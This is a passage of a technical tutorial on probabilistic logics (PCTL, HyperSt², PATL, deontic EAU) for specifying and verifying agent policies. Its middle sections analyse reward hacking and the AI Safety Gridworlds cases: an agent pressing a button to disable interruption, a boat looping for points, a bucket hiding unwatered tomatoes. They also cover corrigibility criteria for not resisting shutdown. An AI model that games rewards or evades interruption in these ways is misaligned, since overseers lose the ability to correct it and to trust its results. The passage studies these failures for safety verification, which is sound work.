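This means the choice of policy changes the probability of success by at most 0.1. The original robot satisfies this because its success probability ranges from 0.9 to 1. PHL allows directly nested temporal operators, as in "fetch coffee and then reach the office", but not nested probability bounds.

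HyperPCTL and PHL are both undecidable when policies can have unlimited memory. Ábrahám and colleagues make HyperPCTL decidable by allowing only memoryless deterministic policies, and translate the problem into logical constraints for an automatic solver. Dimitrova and colleagues keep the general policies and offer methods that can prove or refute formulas from a fragment of PHL.

### Optimality as a formula

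HyperSt² combines the comparison of runs with coalitions, and its policy quantifiers may appear inside probability operators. On an MDP, the existence of an optimal policy becomes

$$\forall s\,\forall s'\;\langle\!\langle1\rangle\!\rangle_s\;\|1\|_{s'}\;\;(\text{init}_s\wedge\text{init}_{s'})\Rightarrow\mathrm{P}(\mathrm{F}\,\text{done}_s)\ge\mathrm{P}(\mathrm{F}\,\text{done}_{s'}).$$

- $\forall s\,\forall s'$ introduces two independent runs and allows each to start in any state.
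- $\langle\!\langle1\rangle\!\rangle_s$ means that agent 1 has some policy for the run from $s$.
- $\|1\|_{s'}$ means "for every policy of agent 1 in the run from $s'$".
- $\text{init}_s\wedge\text{init}_{s'}$ limits the comparison to runs that both begin in the initial state.
- The inequality requires the first policy to succeed at least as often as the second.

Removing the quantifier $\langle\!\langle1\rangle\!\rangle_s$ and assigning a particular policy to the run from $s$ turns the formula into the statement that this policy is optimal. For a trained policy on an MDP, a model checker can test this without a hyperlogic by computing the policy's success probability and comparing it with the maximum over all policies. With the quantifier, the formula is true of every finite MDP, because some policy always attains the maximum.

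The formula is no longer trivial when there is an opponent. Gerlach and colleagues add $\|2\|_{s,s'}$, which lets agent 2 follow any policy, as long as it follows the same one in both runs. Agent 1's policy must then be best against each policy agent 2 might follow, which is a stronger requirement than having the best guarantee. In the robot and person example, suppose the model ends after two attempts. If the first aisle is clear, acting fast succeeds with probability 0.9. Acting slow and then fast succeeds with probability 0.95 if the person keeps the aisle clear, but only 0.85 if they crowd it afterwards. The best first move depends on what the person will do next, so no robot policy is best against every policy the person might follow, although the robot can still guarantee 0.85.

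The example compares probabilities of success because HyperSt² has no operator for expected reward. Gerlach and colleagues leave that to future work, as *HyperPCTL* did with costs in 2018. Among the game logics above, only rPATL has reward operators, but it cannot compare two policies. Defining reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward while doing badly at the intended task, requires both reward operators and the ability to compare two policies.

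For discounted rewards, an engineer can avoid the gap by changing the model. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and $R$. Let each step end the run with probability $1-\gamma$, and when a run ends on a step with reward $r$, send it to a state "paid" with probability $r/R$ and to "unpaid" otherwise. A policy then reaches "paid" with probability

$$\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k(1-\gamma)\frac{\mathbb{E}[r_k]}{R}=\frac{1-\gamma}{R}\,V,$$

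where $V$ is its expected discounted reward. The factor is the same for every policy, so the optimality formula with "paid" in place of "done" picks out exactly the reward-optimal policies.

### Deciding HyperSt²

Gerlach and colleagues prove that HyperSt² is undecidable for randomised policies with unlimited memory by reducing PCTL synthesis to it. They translate a PCTL formula $\Phi$ into $\forall s\,\langle\!\langle1\rangle\!\rangle_s(\text{init}_s\Rightarrow\Phi_s)$. HyperSt² keeps the chosen policy and its memory throughout $\Phi$, so the new formula is true exactly when a single policy satisfies all of $\Phi$. An algorithm for HyperSt² would therefore solve PCTL synthesis, which is undecidable.

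If each policy may have at most $k$ memory modes, the problem becomes decidable. A policy is then a finite list of numbers, and an algorithm can translate the formula into equations and inequalities over the real numbers. For a memoryless policy of the original robot, let $x$ be the probability of acting fast and $p$ the probability of success. "Some policy succeeds with probability at least 0.95" becomes

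$$\exists x\,\exists p\;\;0\le x\le1,\quad p=0.9x+(1-x)(0.5+0.5p),\quad p\ge0.95.$$

The product of $x$ and $p$ makes the equation nonlinear, but Collins gave an algorithm for such problems. Here the solutions are the policies with $x\le1/3$. If the robot can also wait, a policy that always waits gives the equation $p=p$, which every number satisfies. The translation prevents this by assigning each state a distance and requiring every state with positive success probability to have a possible move to the target or to a state with a smaller distance.

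*Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL\* Constraints* uses a similar idea for PCTL\*, which allows temporal operators directly inside one another. Its algorithm also derives a system of equalities and inequalities whose solutions are the policies. Decidable problems can still be impractical to solve. Comparing $n$ runs in a model with $|S|$ states produces up to $(k|S|)^n$ combinations of states and modes, and the general algorithm for real arithmetic takes time doubly exponential in the number of variables.

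Restricting policies to memoryless deterministic ones avoids real arithmetic because there are only finitely many of them. An algorithm can try them all and solve linear equations for each choice in exponential time, so the problem is in EXPTIME. A grid with 14 states and four actions has $4^{14}$ such policies, about 268 million, and comparing every policy with every other involves about $7\times10^{16}$ pairs. The best known lower bound is PSPACE-hardness, which HyperSt² inherits from HyperPCTL on Markov chains. Nobody has shown whether polynomial space is enough in general.

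For a fixed number of runs, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The combined Markov chain then has polynomially many states, so its equations are easy to solve, and the remaining difficulty comes from the policy quantifiers. An algorithm can guess a policy for each "some" and search for a counterexample to each "every". Each alternation between the two moves the problem up one level of the polynomial hierarchy, which lies inside PSPACE. The lower bound holds even for one run, by a reduction from deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, in which choices of actions represent truth values.

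### When the agent cannot see the state

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the current state. An agent with a camera usually has only an observation, and several states may look the same to it. Its policy must then choose the same action after histories that produced the same observations.

This makes even simple questions undecidable. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) cites a 2003 result by Madani, Hanks and Condon that finding the maximum probability of reaching a target is undecidable for policies with unlimited memory. It is still possible to decide, in exponential time, whether some policy reaches the target with probability exactly 1. With full observation, linear programming finds the maximum probability in polynomial time. Belardinelli and colleagues report that PATL\*, the extension of PATL with freely combined temporal operators, is undecidable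 for agents with perfect memory, even with only one agent.

The difficulty comes from probabilistic automata, which read a word one letter at a time and move at random after each letter. No algorithm can decide whether some word takes such an automaton to an accepting state with probability above a given number $\lambda$. This becomes a problem about policies when the letters become actions and an added "stop" action leads from accepting states to a goal and from all others to failure. An agent that observes nothing can only commit to a sequence of actions, which is a word, or choose at random among such sequences. Choosing at random averages the words' probabilities of success, so the agent can reach the goal with probability above $\lambda$ exactly when some word takes the automaton to an accepting state with probability above $\lambda$.

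Undecidability can arise even without a policy to choose. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (2015) considers a purely random process and an observer who remembers everything they have seen. It proves that no algorithm can decide whether the observer might ever assign a fact a probability above a given constant. The proof again uses probabilistic automata, with the observations as letters.

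Limiting memory also helps with PATL. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives PATL's policies an explicit memory bound, and notes that the problem is undecidable without one. For coalitions that use memoryless deterministic policies, Belardinelli and colleagues prove that checking PATL is $\Delta_2^P$-complete, where $\Delta_2^P$ is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with access to a solver for NP problems. Their algorithm guesses the coalition's policy, deletes the actions that policy rules out and merges all other agents into one opponent. This leaves an ordinary MDP, on which the algorithm checks a PCTL formula.

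An engineer can still check one trained policy with finite memory, because its induced Markov chain is finite whether or not the agent can see the state.

### What a memory limit costs

A policy found by searching a restricted class also answers the unrestricted question, but if the search finds none, the result applies only to that class.

For example, no memoryless deterministic policy for the original robot meets the requirement $\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.95}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{done}]\wedge\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.6}[\mathrm{X}\,\text{done}]$, because always-fast fails the first part and always-slow fails the second. But a memoryless policy that acts fast with probability 1/3 meets both parts, since it succeeds eventually with probability 0.95 and on the first step with probability 0.633. The robot needs memory to meet $\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.95}[\mathrm{F}^{\le2}\,\text{done}]$, because memoryless policies reach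 only about 0.903 even with randomisation.

The asymmetry is reversed for claims about every policy. A counterexample from the restricted class is conclusive, but a proof that all memoryless policies are safe does not cover a recurrent network. Calling a policy optimal is also a claim about every policy. With a two-step deadline, the policy that reaches 0.903 is optimal among memoryless policies but far from optimal among all policies.

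Restricting the policy class can also weaken the opponents. HyperSt² restricts all agents to the same class, so a guarantee over memoryless policies covers only memoryless opponents. For a single bound on the probability of reaching a target, the guarantee still extends to all opponents. Once the coalition's memoryless policy is fixed, its opponents face an MDP, in which some memoryless policy is as effective against the coalition as any other policy. This does not hold in general for deadlines or comparisons between runs. SGL is more conservative because it allows the remaining agents memory and randomisation even when the named coalition has neither.

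An engineer can repeat the search with one memory mode, then two, then three, and will eventually find a policy if one with finite memory exists. Otherwise the search never ends, whether there is no policy at all or only one that needs infinite memory. If every satisfiable PCTL formula had a policy with finite memory, this search would eventually confirm each of them, and synthesis would be no harder than the halting problem. Synthesis is harder, so some PCTL formulas can be satisfied only by policies with infinite memory.

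## Safety properties written as formulas

"Don't hurt anyone" leaves open how certain the operator has to be, over what period, and whether the robot must still do its job. A formula settles these questions, sometimes in a way that its author did not intend. Here are four common requirements, with one formula for each:

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| avoid harm | $\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.95}[\mathrm{G}\,\neg\text{hurt}]$ |
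| reach the goal without harm on the way | $\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.95}[\neg\text{hurt}\;\mathrm{U}\;\text{done}]$ |
| recover from every fault within $k$ steps | $\mathrm{P}_{\ge1}[\mathrm{G}(\text{fault}\rightarrow\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.9}[\mathrm{F}^{\le k}\,\text{ok}])]$ |
| keep the average cost low | $\mathrm{R}_{\le10}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{done}]$ |

A robot that waits forever satisfies the avoidance formula $\mathrm{G}\,\neg\text{hurt}$, because the formula does not require it to complete the task. The single label "hurt" also does not distinguish a bruise from a death, or one injury from ten; the model needs separate labels for that. The formula covers the whole run, so if a robot makes endless deliveries, each with the same positive chance of harm, the formula has probability 0 however small that chance is. The robot's operator needs a limit, such as "no harm in the first 1,000 deliveries".

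A robot that waits forever does not satisfy the until formula. If a robot can hurt someone and still deliver, the until formula is also stricter than requiring $\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.95}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{done}]$ and $\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.95}[\mathrm{G}\,\neg\text{hurt}]$ separately. Under the separate formulas, 5 per cent of runs may fail to deliver and a different 5 per cent may hurt someone, so only 90 per cent are guaranteed to deliver without hurting anyone. However, the until formula does not cover anything after the delivery, including harm on the way home.

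The recovery formula requires a 0.9 chance of recovery from each fault, but does not limit how many faults occur. Dropping the inner operator gives $\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.9}[\mathrm{G}(\text{fault}\rightarrow\mathrm{F}^{\le k}\,\text{ok})]$, which requires a 0.9 chance that the robot recovers in time from every fault in the run. If faults keep occurring and each recovery succeeds independently with probability 0.99, the recovery formula is true, but the probability in the second is 0.

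A policy can satisfy a bound on expected cost and still have rare runs with very high costs. For example, a task that costs 1 in 99 per cent of runs and 901 in the rest has an average cost of 10. If costs cannot be negative, an average of 10 does guarantee that at most 10 per cent of runs cost 100 or more. An engineer who needs a tighter limit can add the running total cost to the state and bound the probability that it exceeds 100, but this makes the model larger.

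### What the model has to record

A formula can refer only to information in the model's states and labels. This limit matters in the small grid environments of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). The agent learns from a visible reward, typically 50 for reaching a goal and −1 per step, in episodes of at most 100 steps. A second reward function, which the agent never sees, measures what the designers want. The paper tested two learning algorithms. Both learned to earn the visible reward quite well, but did poorly on the hidden one where the two rewards differed.

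**Safe interruptibility.** In one environment, the direct route to the goal crosses a cell that has a 0.5 probability of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent can disable this interruption by taking a detour over a button. It earns 50 minus the number of steps if it reaches the goal and about −100 if it is interrupted. A direct route of $n$ steps therefore earns about $0.5(50-n)-0.5\cdot100=-25-n/2$ on average, and a detour of $m$ steps earns $50-m$. A reward-optimal agent presses the button unless the detour takes more than about $75+n/2$ steps.

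If the state records whether the agent has pressed the button, $\mathrm{P}_{\ge1}[\mathrm{G}\,\neg\text{disabled}]$ forbids pressing it. But Leike and colleagues want an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, and an agent could satisfy the formula while avoiding the interruption cell in some other way. Ruling that out requires a comparison, for example with how often the agent would enter the cell if it never caused interruptions. Their hidden reward approximates this comparison by counting only episodes without an interruption, which they admit can fail if the agent knows in advance whether one is coming. They also describe safe interruptibility as a property of learning algorithms, which a formula about one finished policy cannot express. When an interruption overrides the agent's action, Q-learning is unaffected, but some other algorithms are affected.

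A label for "disabled" covers only the ways of disabling the switch that the engineer thought of. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead defines the switch as functional in a state if waiting there and then receiving a human command to shut down leads to shutdown. This definition requires the model to include human commands and shutdown states. The paper also adopts five existing criteria for corrigibility, or openness to human correction: the agent shuts down when asked, does not prevent shutdown, does not cause it, passes these traits on to any agents it builds, and otherwise pursues its task. The first criterion can be written as $\mathrm{P}_{\ge1}[\mathrm{G}(\text{asked}\rightarrow\mathrm{P}_{\ge1}[\mathrm{X}\,\text{off}])]$. The fourth requires a model that includes the agents it builds.

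Nayebi also claims to prove that no single reward function can secure all five criteria. The proof assumes that the agent has an action that permanently replaces its reward with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward, so it does not apply to models without such an action. As a remedy, Nayebi proposes a weighted sum of five utilities, in which the safety terms outweigh the task. The exact result for this sum is for a one-step game with no reward-replacing action.

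**Side effects.** In another environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. The short route pushes it into a corner, where it stays for good, and a longer route pushes it to a place from which the agent could push it back. The visible reward ignores the box. Here the state must include the box's position, with a label "home" for where it started. The designers do not require the agent to return the box, only to keep that option open:

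$$\mathrm{P}_{\ge1}[\mathrm{G}\,\neg\mathrm{P}_{<1}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{home}]].$$

To check a trained policy, an engineer first finds the states of the MDP from which some policy returns the box with probability 1, then checks that the trained policy never leaves those states. The inner operator must range over all policies because the trained policy itself may never return the box.

The formula protects the box but not an object missing from the model, such as a vase. Comparing the agent's effects with the effects of doing nothing avoids listing every object in the formula, although the model must still include them. Leike and colleagues point out that this baseline works poorly when doing nothing leads to a bad result. It may also lead an agent to undo the useful effects of its task after finishing it.

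**Reward gaming.** In the boat race, the agent earns a reward of 3 each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Stepping back and forth over one tile earns as much as sailing around the track. A requirement to visit the far side would rule this out, but the boat could then shuttle between the two sides. Counting laps, as the hidden reward does, requires a state that records net clockwise movement.

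In the tomato garden, the visible reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. If the agent puts a bucket over its head, all the tomatoes look watered, even though each one still dries out with probability 0.03 per step. A formula about how the tomatoes look has the same flaw as the reward, so the model needs separate labels for "looks watered" and "is watered". An engineer can supply both labels in a simulator but perhaps not on a real robot.

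### Reward hacking

In these environments, one policy can score higher than another on the visible reward and lower on the hidden one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a definition. They call the reward that the agent optimises the proxy and the one that people care about the true reward. The pair is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward:

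$$\exists\sigma\,\exists\sigma'\;\;\mathrm{R}_{\text{proxy}}(\sigma)<\mathrm{R}_{\text{proxy}}(\sigma')\;\wedge\;\mathrm{R}_{\text{true}}(\sigma)>\mathrm{R}_{\text{true}}(\sigma').$$

Here $\mathrm{R}(\sigma)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\sigma$. Logics that compare policies are undecidable in general, but linear programming can check this formula on a finite MDP. The program's variables are $t$ and the visit counts $x$ for $\sigma$ and $x'$ for $\sigma'$, with each set of counts subject to the linear equations for visits. The program maximises $t$ subject to $r_{\text{proxy}}\cdot(x'-x)\ge t$ and $r_{\text{true}}\cdot(x-x')\ge t$. The pair of reward functions is hackable exactly when the maximum is positive.

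Suppose the delivery robot's true objective is the probability of "not hurt", which is $1-0.1y$, where $y$ is again the probability that the robot ever acts fast. The proxy is the robot's expected reward, $3+0.5y$. Every change that raises the proxy lowers the true objective, so the pair is hackable.

If the operator subtracts a penalty $c$ for harm, the proxy becomes $3+(0.5-0.1c)\,y$. If $c$ is below 5, the pair is still hackable. If $c$ is exactly 5, every policy earns 3, so the proxy gives no guidance. If $c$ is above 5, the proxy ranks policies by safety, just as the true objective does. Discounting raises the penalty needed, which is why a penalty of 7 still left always-fast ahead in the earlier discounted example.

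Skalse and colleagues prove that, given enough policies to choose from, these are the only possibilities in any finite MDP. They call two rewards equivalent if they rank all policies alike, and a reward trivial if it gives every policy the same value. Suppose the set of available policies contains an open set, which means, roughly, some policy together with all policies sufficiently close to it. Then any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on the set are equivalent on it. The set of all memoryless policies qualifies, whatever the transition probabilities. (The paper's abstract states that one of the rewards must be constant, which leaves out the equivalent pairs.)

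The proof rests on the fact that expected reward is linear in visit counts. Write a policy's visit counts as a vector $x$, so that its two expected rewards are $r_1\cdot x$ and $r_2\cdot x$, and remove from $r_1$ and $r_2$ any part that contributes equally for every policy. If neither remaining vector is zero and they point in different directions, let

$$d=\frac{r_1}{\lVert r_1\rVert}-\frac{r_2}{\lVert r_2\rVert}.$$

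Then $r_1\cdot d>0$ and $r_2\cdot d<0$, so a small step along $d$ raises one reward and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues show that an open set of policies has an open set of visit counts, so a small enough step stays within that set. Such a $d$ exists unless $r_1$ and $r_2$ point the same way, in which case the rewards are equivalent.

The problem remains if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain open sets and the theorem therefore applies to them.

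A proxy reward can be unhackable when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must decide on each room with certainty, this pair of rewards is unhackable, because any increase in proxy reward adds at least 1 to the true reward, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Randomisation makes even the first proxy hackable. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.5, earns more proxy reward than cleaning only the kitchen with certainty, but half the true reward.

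Their second theorem was meant to guarantee a useful unhackable proxy for any finite set that contains two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects it by requiring that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. For example, if the delivery robot can only choose between the always-fast and always-slow policies, any non-trivial proxy either ranks them as the true reward does or reverses them, so it is either equivalent to the true reward or hackable.

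Almost every proxy is hackable under this definition, which requires only that a bad change of policy exists, not that training would ever make it. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" and cite an experimental study by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts harmless cases, such as a dish-washing robot that could have solved climate change instead.

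Later work compares fewer policies. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a definition under which hacking occurs if optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward produces a policy with less true reward than a reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the definition of Skalse and colleagues but applies it only to the optimised policy and a reference policy, and proves that its repaired reward is unhackable on that pair. Unhackability is easier to prove for a single pair, but the guarantee depends on the reference. For example, always-fast does worse on safety than always-slow, but comparing it with another policy that always acts fast would not reveal the problem.

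### What rewards, LTL and PCTL can each express

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, by Subramani, Williams and colleagues, compares 17 ways of stating objectives by the rankings of memoryless policies that each can produce. Discounted reward and LTL, which ranks policies by the probability that they satisfy a formula, can each produce rankings that the other cannot. Replacing a discounted reward with an LTL formula would therefore make some objectives expressible but rule out others.

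An LTL formula is either true or false of a path. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces one path, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0 or 1. Unlike a reward function, an LTL formula therefore cannot strictly rank three such policies, for example three routes with penalties of 1, 2 and 3.

Discounted reward is limited in a different way because its value changes continuously with the policy. Suppose the delivery robot takes the action slow with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and otherwise waits. It eventually delivers with probability 1 if $\varepsilon>0$ and never delivers if $\varepsilon=0$. LTL ranks all positive values of $\varepsilon$ equally and above 0. A discounted reward cannot reproduce this ranking because, by continuity, if it gives all positive values the same score, it must give 0 that score too. An undiscounted reward of 1 for reaching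 "done" reproduces the LTL ranking.

Reward functions can fail to produce many of the possible orderings of even a few deterministic policies. In a model with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions could produce only 12 of the 24 strict orderings of those policies.

PCTL, which is not among the 17 formalisms, divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Discounted reward and the probability of an LTL formula cannot always make the same division. Suppose the original robot acts fast with probability $x$ at every choice. It meets the requirement "done with probability at least 0.95" when $x\le1/3$. For $0<x<1$, any discounted expected reward and the probability of any LTL formula are ratios of polynomials in $x$. Such a function cannot be constant up to $1/3$ and lower afterwards, so it cannot rank all acceptable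 policies equally and the others below them. But a PCTL formula does not rank the acceptable policies against each other, so engineers often combine a PCTL constraint with a reward to maximise.

Nested PCTL formulas can also describe the risk an agent faces partway through a run. Suppose one robot enters a corridor and then has an even chance of reaching "done" or "hurt". Another robot enters one of two identically labelled corridors with equal probability, and one corridor always leads to "done" while the other always leads to "hurt". Both robots produce the same label sequences with the same probabilities, so no LTL formula or label-based reward can distinguish them. The formula $\mathrm{P}_{\ge1}[\mathrm{X}\,\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.5}[\mathrm{X}\,\text{done}]]$ is true only of the first robot, because the second may enter the corridor that always leads to "hurt".

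Ohlmann and colleagues prove that some nested formulas have no equivalent without nesting, even within their restricted fragment of PCTL. They also give an example in which lowering the overall risk conflicts with staying out of risky positions. The policy most likely to avoid a bad event does so with probability 3/4, but has only a 1/2 chance of never entering a high-risk state. Another policy raises that second chance to 2/3.

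Their experiments show a similar trade-off on a 7-by-7 grid. A robot must pass a central wall while avoiding the edges, and the floor becomes very slippery towards the left. The algorithm looks for the policy most likely to keep the robot, until it reaches the goal, in positions from which it has at least a 0.6 chance of avoiding the edges. The resulting policy takes the right-hand corridor, which has a higher average risk of reaching an edge but is less likely to lead to a high-risk position. On a second grid, where the wall has a hole, the robot keeps close to the wall. Both grids are small, so the experiments show that the method runs but not how it scales. Ohlmann and colleagues knew of no other algorithm for such formulas to compare it with.

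### Formulas that are true for the wrong reason

A formula can hold vacuously, without the behaviour it was meant to require. If the model contains no faults, "every fault leads to recovery" is true of every policy. If an engineer misspells the label $\text{hurt}$ so that no state has it, $\mathrm{G}\,\neg\text{hurt}$ is also true of every policy. A simple test is to check that the triggering event has positive probability.

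This test is not enough when the formula allows some failures. Suppose a fault occurs in 8 per cent of runs and the robot never recovers. Then the formula $\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.9}[\mathrm{G}(\text{fault}\rightarrow\mathrm{F}^{\le k}\,\text{ok})]$ is still true, because 92 per cent of runs have no fault. An engineer can expose the problem by starting the model in a fault state and computing the probability of recovery.

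Weak until has a similar limitation. The grid formula of Ohlmann and colleagues requires the robot to stay safe until it reaches the goal, or forever if it never does, so a robot that stays put in a safe place can satisfy it. This is reasonable for a safety requirement if another formula requires the robot to reach the goal.

The choice of threshold also needs justification. "Done with probability at least 0.95" allows one delivery in 20 to hurt someone, or about 50 in 1,000. Suppose the operator accepts a 1 per cent chance of any harm in 1,000 independent deliveries. Each delivery must then be harmless with probability at least $0.99^{1/1000}$, or about 0.99999. The robot may act fast in at most about one delivery in 10,000, which raises its expected reward from 3 to only 3.00005. A threshold this high also requires a model with accurate small probabilities, which a few hundred test runs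 cannot establish.

### Formulas learned from examples

Engineers can also infer a formula from policies they have already judged good or bad. Roy and colleagues built PriTL, a tool that takes the Markov chains of both groups and enumerates LTL formulas, starting with the shortest. For each formula, it computes the lowest probability of satisfaction among the good policies, $p$, and the highest among the bad ones, $n$. If $p$ exceeds $n$ by more than 0.05, the tool returns the formula with the threshold $(p+n)/2$. Otherwise, it tries to combine several formulas with "and" or "or".

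One test of PriTL used an 8-by-8 frozen lake with two campsites, several holes and slippery ice. Ten good policies had learned to reach a campsite while avoiding the holes, and ten bad ones had learned only to reach a campsite. PriTL correctly identified the difference in 1.77 seconds, returning $\mathrm{P}_{>0.76}[\mathrm{G}\,\neg\text{hole}]$, which means that the probability of never entering a hole is above 0.76. That threshold is the midpoint between the probabilities for the worst good policy and the best bad one, so it would change with the sample and is not a judgement about acceptable risk.

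A learned formula can also leave out a safety requirement. In another test, the good policies had learned to visit both campsites and avoid the holes, while each bad policy had learned to visit only one campsite and avoid the holes. PriTL returned

$$\mathrm{P}_{>0.5}[\mathrm{F}\,a]\wedge\mathrm{P}_{>0.99}[\mathrm{F}\,b],$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the campsites. The holes do not appear, because avoiding them did not separate the two groups. An engineer who used this formula to approve new policies could accept one that visits both campsites and then falls into a hole.

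For the task "visit $a$, then $b$", Roy and colleagues compared policies that succeeded with probability at least 0.95 to weaker ones from earlier in training. From 10 policies, the tool learned only that good policies reach $b$ with probability above 0.97. From larger samples of up to 60, it also learned a bound of 0.94 on the probability of reaching $a$, but it still did not learn the order of the visits.

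The search is exhaustive within its limits on formula size and nesting, so finding no formula is also informative. Roy and colleagues used PriTL to compare two versions of a protocol for exchanging secrets. It found a formula that distinguished the versions for one to five secrets, but none for six or seven. In those two cases, no single probability bound on an LTL formula within the limits separated the versions by more than 0.05.

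## Obligations derived from expected reward

Engineers can also derive requirements from the reward function by working out what every reward-optimal policy does. This shows what behaviour the reward encourages, which may not be what its designer intended. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas created Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU) for this purpose. EAU is a deontic logic (a logic of obligation, permission and prohibition) that adds two operators from stit logic to PCTL.

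### "Sees to it that" and "ought to"

In stit logic, an action $K$ at a moment $m$ is the set of paths that remain possible once the agent has taken it. Write $|A|_m$ for the paths through $m$ on which a statement $A$ is true. An agent $\alpha$ sees to it that $A$ if $A$ is true on every path that its action leaves open:

$$m/h\models[\alpha\;\mathrm{cstit}:A]\quad\text{if and only if}\quad \mathrm{Choice}(h)\subseteq|A|_m.$$

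Here $h$ is the path that the run follows, and $\mathrm{Choice}(h)$ is the action at $m$ that contains $h$. The "c" stands for the logician Brian Chellas. If the delivery robot acts fast and happens to deliver, it has not seen to it that it delivers, because acting fast could also have led to "hurt". It has, however, seen to it that the probability of delivering is at least 0.9.

The obligation operator uses the same idea but looks at the best actions instead of the one taken:

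$$m/h\models\otimes[\alpha\;\mathrm{cstit}:A]\quad\text{if and only if}\quad K\subseteq|A|_m\text{ for every optimal action }K.$$

An action is optimal if no other action at that moment has a higher expected value, assuming the agent chooses optimally from then on. A prohibition is an obligation to ensure the opposite, and a permission is the absence of a prohibition.

The five-path example used in the discussion of unravelling shows how the operators work. The agent first chooses $K_1$ or $K_2$. If it chooses $K_1$, it then chooses $K_3$ or $K_4$.

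| Path | Actions | Probability under those actions | True statements | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $K_1$, $K_3$ | 1.0 | $A$ | 7 |
| 2 | $K_1$, $K_4$ | 0.7 | $B$, $H$ | 8 |
| 3 | $K_1$, $K_4$ | 0.3 | $B$, $T$ | 4 |
| 4 | $K_2$ | 0.5 | $B$, $H$ | 10 |
| 5 | $K_2$ | 0.5 | $B$, $T$ | 5 |

$K_3$ is worth 7 and $K_4$ is worth 6.8, so $K_1$ is worth 7. $K_2$ is worth 7.5 and is the only optimal first action. $B$ is true on both paths of $K_2$, so the agent ought to see to it that $B$. It has no obligation to ensure $H$, because path 5 is still possible, but it ought to ensure that $H$ has a probability of at least 0.5.

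An older logic, dominance act utilitarianism, ranks actions without probabilities. One action ranks above another only if its possible values dominate the other's. The values are 7, 8 and 4 for $K_1$ and 10 and 5 for $K_2$, so neither action dominates. Both count as optimal, and since $K_1$ allows path 1, the agent has no obligation to ensure $B$. Expected value ranks the actions in many such cases and therefore creates obligations that the older logic does not.

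Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, in their example and their algorithm, fix the action first and then evaluate the PCTL formula over the choices that remain. A PCTL formula is true or false of a state, so it holds on all the paths through a moment or on none. If these definitions were applied to PCTL literally, every available action would ensure the same PCTL formulas, and the agent would be obliged to ensure only what is true whatever it does. With the action fixed first, $K_2$ ensures $\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.5}[H]$, but $K_1$ does not, because the agent could go on to choose $K_3$, which makes $H$ impossible.

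Several principles follow from the definition. If an agent ought to ensure $A$, then some available action ensures it:

$$\otimes[\alpha\;\mathrm{cstit}:A]\rightarrow\Diamond[\alpha\;\mathrm{cstit}:A],$$

where $\Diamond$ means "on some path through this moment". This is the principle that ought implies can. Without the $\Diamond$ the formula would be false, because an agent that takes $K_1$ ought to ensure $B$ and does not. An agent also never has an obligation to ensure $A$ together with an obligation to ensure $\neg A$. The proofs need at least one optimal action, which exists because the logic assumes finitely many actions at each moment. The least bad action is therefore always optimal, even if every available action is terrible.

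An agent also ought to ensure anything that follows from its obligations. A robot that ought to ensure $\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.9}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{done}]$ also ought to ensure $\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.3}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{done}]$, along with every statement that is true on all paths. Any agent therefore has a huge number of trivial obligations, which is a practical problem for an engineer who wants to list the interesting ones.

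### One step or the whole strategy

Now suppose path 1 is worth 10 instead of 7. $K_3$ is then worth 10, so $K_1$ is also worth 10 and becomes the only optimal first action. An agent that acts optimally throughout takes $K_1$ and then $K_3$, which makes $A$ true. Yet under the definition above, it is not obliged to ensure $A$, because the paths through $K_4$, where $A$ is false, are still possible after $K_1$.

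Under this one-step ought, the value of $K_1$ is calculated with optimal later choices, but $K_1$ guarantees only what is true whatever the later choices are. The strategic ought, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use in their 2024 paper, is based on optimal choices in both cases, so an agent ought to ensure $A$ if $A$ is true under every reward-optimal policy.

| Value of path 1 | Optimal first action | One-step ought | Strategic ought |
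|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $K_2$ | $B$ | $B$ |
| 10 | $K_1$ | neither $A$ nor $B$ | $A$ |

The strategic ought describes an agent that never makes a mistake later, while the more cautious one-step ought covers an agent that chooses well now but might do anything afterwards.

### Checking an obligation

For the one-step ought, the 2022 algorithm uses value iteration to find the optimal actions in the starting state. For each optimal action, it builds a model in which only that action is available at the first moment, and passes the model to PRISM. The agent has the obligation if the PCTL formula is true in all these models.

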